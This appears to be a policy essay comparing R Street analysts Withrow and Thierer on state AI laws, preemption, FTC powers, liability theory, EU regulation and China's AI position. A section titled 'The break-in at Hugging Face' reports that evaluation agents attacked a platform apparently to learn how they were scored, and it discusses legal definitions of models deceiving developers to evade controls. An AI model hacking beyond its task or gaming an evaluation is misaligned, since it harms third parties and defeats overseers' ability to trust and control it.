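In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2* (2025), Thierer opposed a Connecticut bill modeled on Colorado's AI Act. The bill was meant to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions," and it called for companies to use "reasonable care" against foreseeable risks. Thierer objected that these terms were open-ended and would make compliance difficult, especially for small companies. Three weeks earlier, he had made much the same objection to a Nebraska bill in *Testimony In Opposition to LB 642* (2025), adding that businesses would have to wait while officials kept reinterpreting the terms, in what he called a "regulatory permitting process."

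He would rather rely on existing laws. Connecticut and federal civil rights laws already ban discrimination in employment, housing and public accommodations. Connecticut also penalizes unfair and deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can bring cases. If these laws turn out to have gaps, legislators can fill them later.

An employer's software might rank job applicants and unintentionally mark down people who took time off to raise children. SB 2 would have pushed the companies involved to look for this problem in advance. Under existing law, a rejected applicant can sue, since discrimination laws make no exception for software. But she first has to suspect the software, and her rejection letter will not mention it. Thierer told the committee that any algorithmic discrimination "that might be discovered" is already illegal, but he did not explain who would discover it.

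Thierer's complaint about vague terms also applies to some of the law he prefers. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in common-law negligence suits, and "unfair" is hardly more precise. He could fairly answer that courts have spent generations working out what reasonable care means, and that they apply it to injuries that have happened, while SB 2 would have applied it to predictions. But that is an objection to acting in advance, which better drafting would not resolve.

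Thierer also said in 2024 that Congress should ideally extend Section 230 to AI systems. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. If Congress extended it, many people harmed by what a chatbot wrote could not sue the company that made it. That would weaken his case for leaving AI to existing law, which relies on such lawsuits to make new rules unnecessary.

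Events in Colorado have mostly supported Withrow. He told Connecticut to treat Colorado's act as a warning, and Colorado's legislature later delayed the act, then replaced it with a lighter one.

### The deal Withrow and Thierer rejected

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Withrow and Thierer urged companies, the public and policymakers to reject a rumored deal over preemption. Under the deal, which the White House was reportedly considering, technology companies would have had to support online safety bills in exchange for preemption.

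Withrow and Thierer considered the Kids Online Safety Act the most damaging bill in the package. The version the Senate passed in 2024 included a duty of care, which they believed would make platforms remove anything that might conceivably contribute to a minor's anxiety or depression. They also believed the FTC would end up deciding which speech was harmful. The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores verify every mobile user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloaded an app. Withrow and Thierer argued that courts had already found such requirements unconstitutional. The third bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness.

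They also doubted that the companies would get much in return. They feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, in which existing state AI laws survive, many new ones follow, and Congress adds federal minimums. Companies would have more rules to follow than before the deal.

Both men put free speech ahead of preemption, or at least ahead of the weak preemption they expected. They wrote that preemption "is not worth a package of unconstitutional, privacy-invading bills," which suggests that they would refuse even a complete override of state AI laws on those terms. But they did not expect anyone to offer one, so the essay leaves this unclear. Nine months earlier, Thierer had been willing to see Congress combine preemption with a transparency law. He will apparently accept some new federal duties alongside preemption, but not duties that restrict speech.

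A more calculating supporter of preemption might have accepted the deal. If the safety bills really are unconstitutional, courts should strike them down, and companies might keep the preemption without the bills' requirements. Withrow and Thierer presumably do not trust the courts to do so quickly or completely. Litigation takes years, and companies might build the age checks in the meantime. That fear is reasonable, but people harmed by AI products face the same delays under existing law, which both men generally want them to rely on.

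### Existing law and the FTC

Section 5 of the FTC Act already bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In *R Street Institute Comments to FTC on ANPRM Impersonation* (2026), Withrow applauds the FTC for using it against scammers who pose as businesses or government offices. But he objects to making platforms liable for scammers' advertisements, and he defends Section 230 much as Thierer does.

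He is warier in *R Street Comments on FTC's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), where he warns that the FTC's guidelines may go beyond both Section 5 and the evidence, and quotes the agency's admission that the effects on consumers "are unclear." He grants that a monopolist with enough data could charge each customer the most they would pay. But he expects that in a competitive market, customers would resent this and rivals would offer them something better.

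Thierer made a similar complaint in 2024, when Biden's executive order encouraged the FTC to police AI more aggressively. Both men cite the FTC's existing powers when they oppose new rules, but object when the agency interprets those powers broadly. These positions are consistent if a narrow reading of the law already covers the serious harms, but otherwise they together leave some people without a remedy.

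Withrow and Thierer differ more in subject than in outlook. Withrow's criticism of Europe concerns its rules for large platforms. In R Street Institute's *Reintroduced American Innovation and Choice Online Act would harm consumers*, he calls the bill a copy of some of Europe's "most regressive regulations." He also told the Miami Herald that it would harm American competitiveness. Thierer criticizes European technology regulation as a whole, including the AI Act, and he brings up China in almost everything he writes about AI. The table includes only views that each man has signed or stated under his own name.

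| Subject | Withrow | Thierer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Use it against fraud, but do not stretch it to condemn personalized pricing in general | Enforce it first and fill gaps later |
| Licensing | No signed statement found | Opposes it, along with a federal AI department |
| The EU | Criticizes the Digital Markets Act; no signed statement found on the AI Act | Criticizes the AI Act and European technology rules generally |
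| Preemption | Rejects a partial version in exchange for online safety bills | Rejects the same deal; wants Congress to bar state rules on frontier models |
| Speech | Opposes mandatory age checks; defends Section 230 | Opposes mandatory age checks; would extend Section 230 to AI |
| Antitrust | Opposes the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and "big is bad" reasoning | No signed statement found |
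| China | No signed statement found | Argues that overregulation would help China catch up |

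## The case for broader rules and the evidence on the points in dispute

In an October 2022 op-ed, Withrow called the EU's "proclivity for precautionary regulation" one reason that almost none of the large technology companies it wants to govern are European. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, quotes him in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) as an example of a common view that she thinks is wrong.

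Bradford argues that a country can have both strict technology rules and successful technology companies. If the United States passed a federal privacy law or insisted on ethical AI development, she says, it would still have the investors, forgiving bankruptcy laws and immigrant talent that its technology industry depends on. Strict rules may also lead to better products. Under the "Porter hypothesis," named after the economist Michael Porter, a company that has to redesign its product to meet a strict rule sometimes makes one that customers prefer, and the gain can exceed the cost of complying. The European Commission similarly argues that people won't use AI they distrust, so safety rules should enlarge the market.

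Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, also emphasizes trust. He testified at the September 2025 House hearing where Thierer proposed barring states from regulating frontier models. In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, Richards (2025) credits the states with the first rules on privacy policies, data breaches and facial recognition, and points out that Silicon Valley boomed while those rules were in force. He grants that too much regulation could be a problem, but he wants states to keep experimenting because AI's harms are still uncertain. Congress could then write a broad law based on the experiments that worked.

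Thierer and Richards both think lawmakers have a lot to learn about AI, which Thierer considers a reason to pause state laws and Richards a reason to let them continue. Thierer objected in his statement that states stop being useful laboratories when one or two large ones in effect set the rule for the whole country.

One of Richards's examples fits national rules better than state ones. He says that without state privacy and security laws, people would still be afraid to give out their credit card details online. But federal law has capped a cardholder's losses from fraud at $50 since the 1970s. The cap supports his claim that law creates trust, though it doesn't show that states have to write the law.

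### Harms too large to pay for

Withrow and Thierer would mostly leave AI to existing law, which relies heavily on lawsuits. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed when lawsuits are enough in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it, works well when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows. It is also cheap to run, since courts do nothing until something goes wrong. It works badly when a company could not pay for the harm or when the victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell concluded that society should generally use liability and regulation together.

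Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. Now suppose a safety measure would remove the risk for $300 million. Society would gain a net $700 million, but the company would lose a net $200 million. A conscientious manager might pay anyway, but the threat of lawsuits justifies only a third of the cost.

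Liability helps less as the possible harm grows. The extreme case is existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, since nobody would be left to sue. James Broughel, an economist who usually argues against regulating AI, concedes that this risk may need stronger measures. His concession is relevant to the state frontier laws, which address catastrophes, but it does not support bans on personalized pricing, where a shop can easily afford to refund an overcharged customer.

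Most harms from AI are also small enough for a large developer to pay for. The usual obstacle is that victims may not sue, which Shavell also identified. A job applicant, for example, won't sue if she never learns that an employer's software marked her down.

Opponents of broad rules can also use Shavell's analysis. If officials cannot tell which models are dangerous, they will delay some safe ones and approve some unsafe ones, and approval might make everybody less careful. Licenses can also protect incumbents, as Thierer argues. These are good objections to licensing, but they are much weaker against a rule that makes developers disclose what they know about their models' risks, because officials would then know more. But disclosure would not make the $10 billion company any more able to pay. A legislature could instead require developers to carry insurance, if any insurer would cover a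 $100 billion loss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Withrow supports using that power against scammers but not against personalized pricing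 in general. He would have to decide which of these uses an AI safety investigation more closely resembles.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to tell California about the attack. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An attack that injured nobody could probably qualify only under the deception provision, and lawyers could dispute whether this one did. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

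The European rules fit the incident better. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, explains how to do this and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

The case gives the free-market side some support, since California and the FTC could act against OpenAI without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. But OpenAI can surely pay for the damage, so the case does not show what happens when a developer causes more harm than it can pay for. California also took four months to sue, in an industry that releases new models every few weeks. A report within five or 15 days could at least warn other developers before their own agents tried something similar.

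### Europe's missing technology companies

Critics of European regulation often point to how few of the largest technology companies are European. McGarry (2025), in *The Consequences of Europe's Tech-Policy Overreaches*, finds that 18 of the world's 25 largest technology companies by market value are American and only two are European. Auer, in *International Digital Regulation Comments*, quotes Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a major report on Europe's competitiveness, as saying that only four of the top 50 are European. These counts cover all technology companies, so they show little about AI in particular.

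Bradford accepts that the gap is real and gives other explanations for it:

- **Fragmented markets:** An American startup can sell to the whole country in one language. A European one faces 24 official languages and many differences in national law. Amazon began by selling English-language books to Americans, and no European bookseller had a comparable market.
- **Capital:** European startups can often raise their first money at home, but struggle to raise the larger sums they need later. American companies invest six times as much in AI.
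- **Bankruptcy:** European laws punish failure more harshly, which discourages people from starting risky companies.
- **Immigration:** Immigrants founded or co-founded 55% of America's billion-dollar startups, and Europe has been worse at attracting such people.
- **Labor law:** It is harder to dismiss workers in Europe, so startups are more cautious about offering generous pay and stock options.

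Her best evidence is that Google and Facebook started in 1998 and 2004, when the EU had few rules for technology companies. The EU's main law on online platforms, from 2000, protected them from liability much as Section 230 does in America. The European Commission did not open its first antitrust investigation of Google until 2010. If strict rules were the main reason Europe has no company like Google, Europe should have produced one before the rules arrived.

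This is a strong argument about the companies that already dominate the internet, though not everyone agrees that Europe's early rules were light. Anupam Chander, a legal scholar whom Bradford cites, argues that strict privacy rules "hobbled internet startups" there. The timing also does not show that later rules cost nothing. Bradford concedes that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, was expensive, especially for small companies. America's 500 largest companies had spent about $7.8 billion on compliance by May 2018, or $16 million each on average. Economists found that many apps left Google's app store after the law took effect, though Bradford suggests that some may have been copycats. She thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions about AI rules.

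A free-market reader could accept much of Bradford's list, because bankruptcy, labor and immigration laws are all regulation, even if nobody wrote them for technology companies. National tax procedures are regulation too, and over 60% of European businesses called them a significant obstacle in a 2019 survey. The Commission defends the AI Act as a way to avoid 27 different national laws, and supporters of federal preemption in Washington make the same kind of argument.

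Withrow claimed only that precautionary regulation was "one of the reasons" for the gap, and Bradford does not show that it contributed nothing. Her argument counts more heavily against the R Street Institute's 2025 statement to the Trump administration that restrictive policies on digital entrepreneurs were largely to blame for Europe's competitiveness crisis. Comparing the number of companies in Europe and America cannot establish that claim, because the two differ in many other ways. Bradford also admits that it is hard to measure how much each of her explanations matters.

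Estimates of compliance costs are more direct evidence. Engine, the startup group, cited several in a letter included in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the Record* (2025). An EU-funded study put the cost of complying with the AI Act at more than $200,000 initially and nearly $80,000 a year afterward. The Center for Data Innovation put the initial cost at nearly $500,000. Engine says a startup at its first stage of funding has about $50,000 a month to spend, so the initial cost would equal four to ten months of spending.

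That could put a small company out of business. But both estimates date from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the act, and the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems.

Will Rinehart of AEI, whose work Thierer cites, has estimated the cost of complying with American bills by having large language models read them and predict how many hours compliance would take. The method is fast enough for legislators to use while drafting a bill. However, only records of what companies spend could confirm its predictions, and developers complying with SB 53 could soon supply some.

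### Chips, rules and China's lag

In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that China had caught up in AI. Ten months earlier, he had told Congress that American companies were firmly in the lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed well with leading American ones at a lower cost. Within two months Alibaba, Tencent and the startup Manus had also released impressive systems. Thierer said that "fear-based policies" would let China win, and he doubted that export controls could hold it back.

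Recent evidence is mixed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

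Chinese models are much closer to American ones than that figure might suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models available to the public. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. This makes Thierer's warning look reasonable, although "caught up" was too strong.

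The two findings are compatible. Epoch AI compared individual data centers, so its 7% is not an estimate for China as a whole. A company with fewer chips can also partly compensate by training its models more efficiently. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that American companies have built but not released, so the lead inside their laboratories may be longer than three months.

Regulation of AI models explains little of America's lead over China. China is short of chips, and state laws that make American developers publish safety plans don't affect that shortage. Chinese developers also face government control. Thierer himself says that DeepSeek has to censor R1 to satisfy the Communist Party, yet Chinese companies have come within months of the lead. America's export controls on chips, which slow China down, are probably the government restriction most clearly connected to the gap.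 Someone who wants America to keep its lead could therefore support both those controls and SB 53.

Only two of the eight parts of Thierer's plan for beating China are mainly about reducing the burden of AI rules. One would override or pause state laws, and the other would have federal agencies review their existing policies. The remaining parts include more energy, more skilled immigrants and support for open-source AI. Congress could adopt most of this plan and still require developers to report serious incidents. Bradford also lists skilled immigrants among the reasons American technology succeeded.

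Still, a three-month lead is short enough that some rules could erase it. If a licensing agency took three months to review each new American model, the best model available to the public might be Chinese by the time the review ended. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models carries some of this risk, depending on how often and how quickly officials used the power. The state frontier laws do not delay releases in this way.
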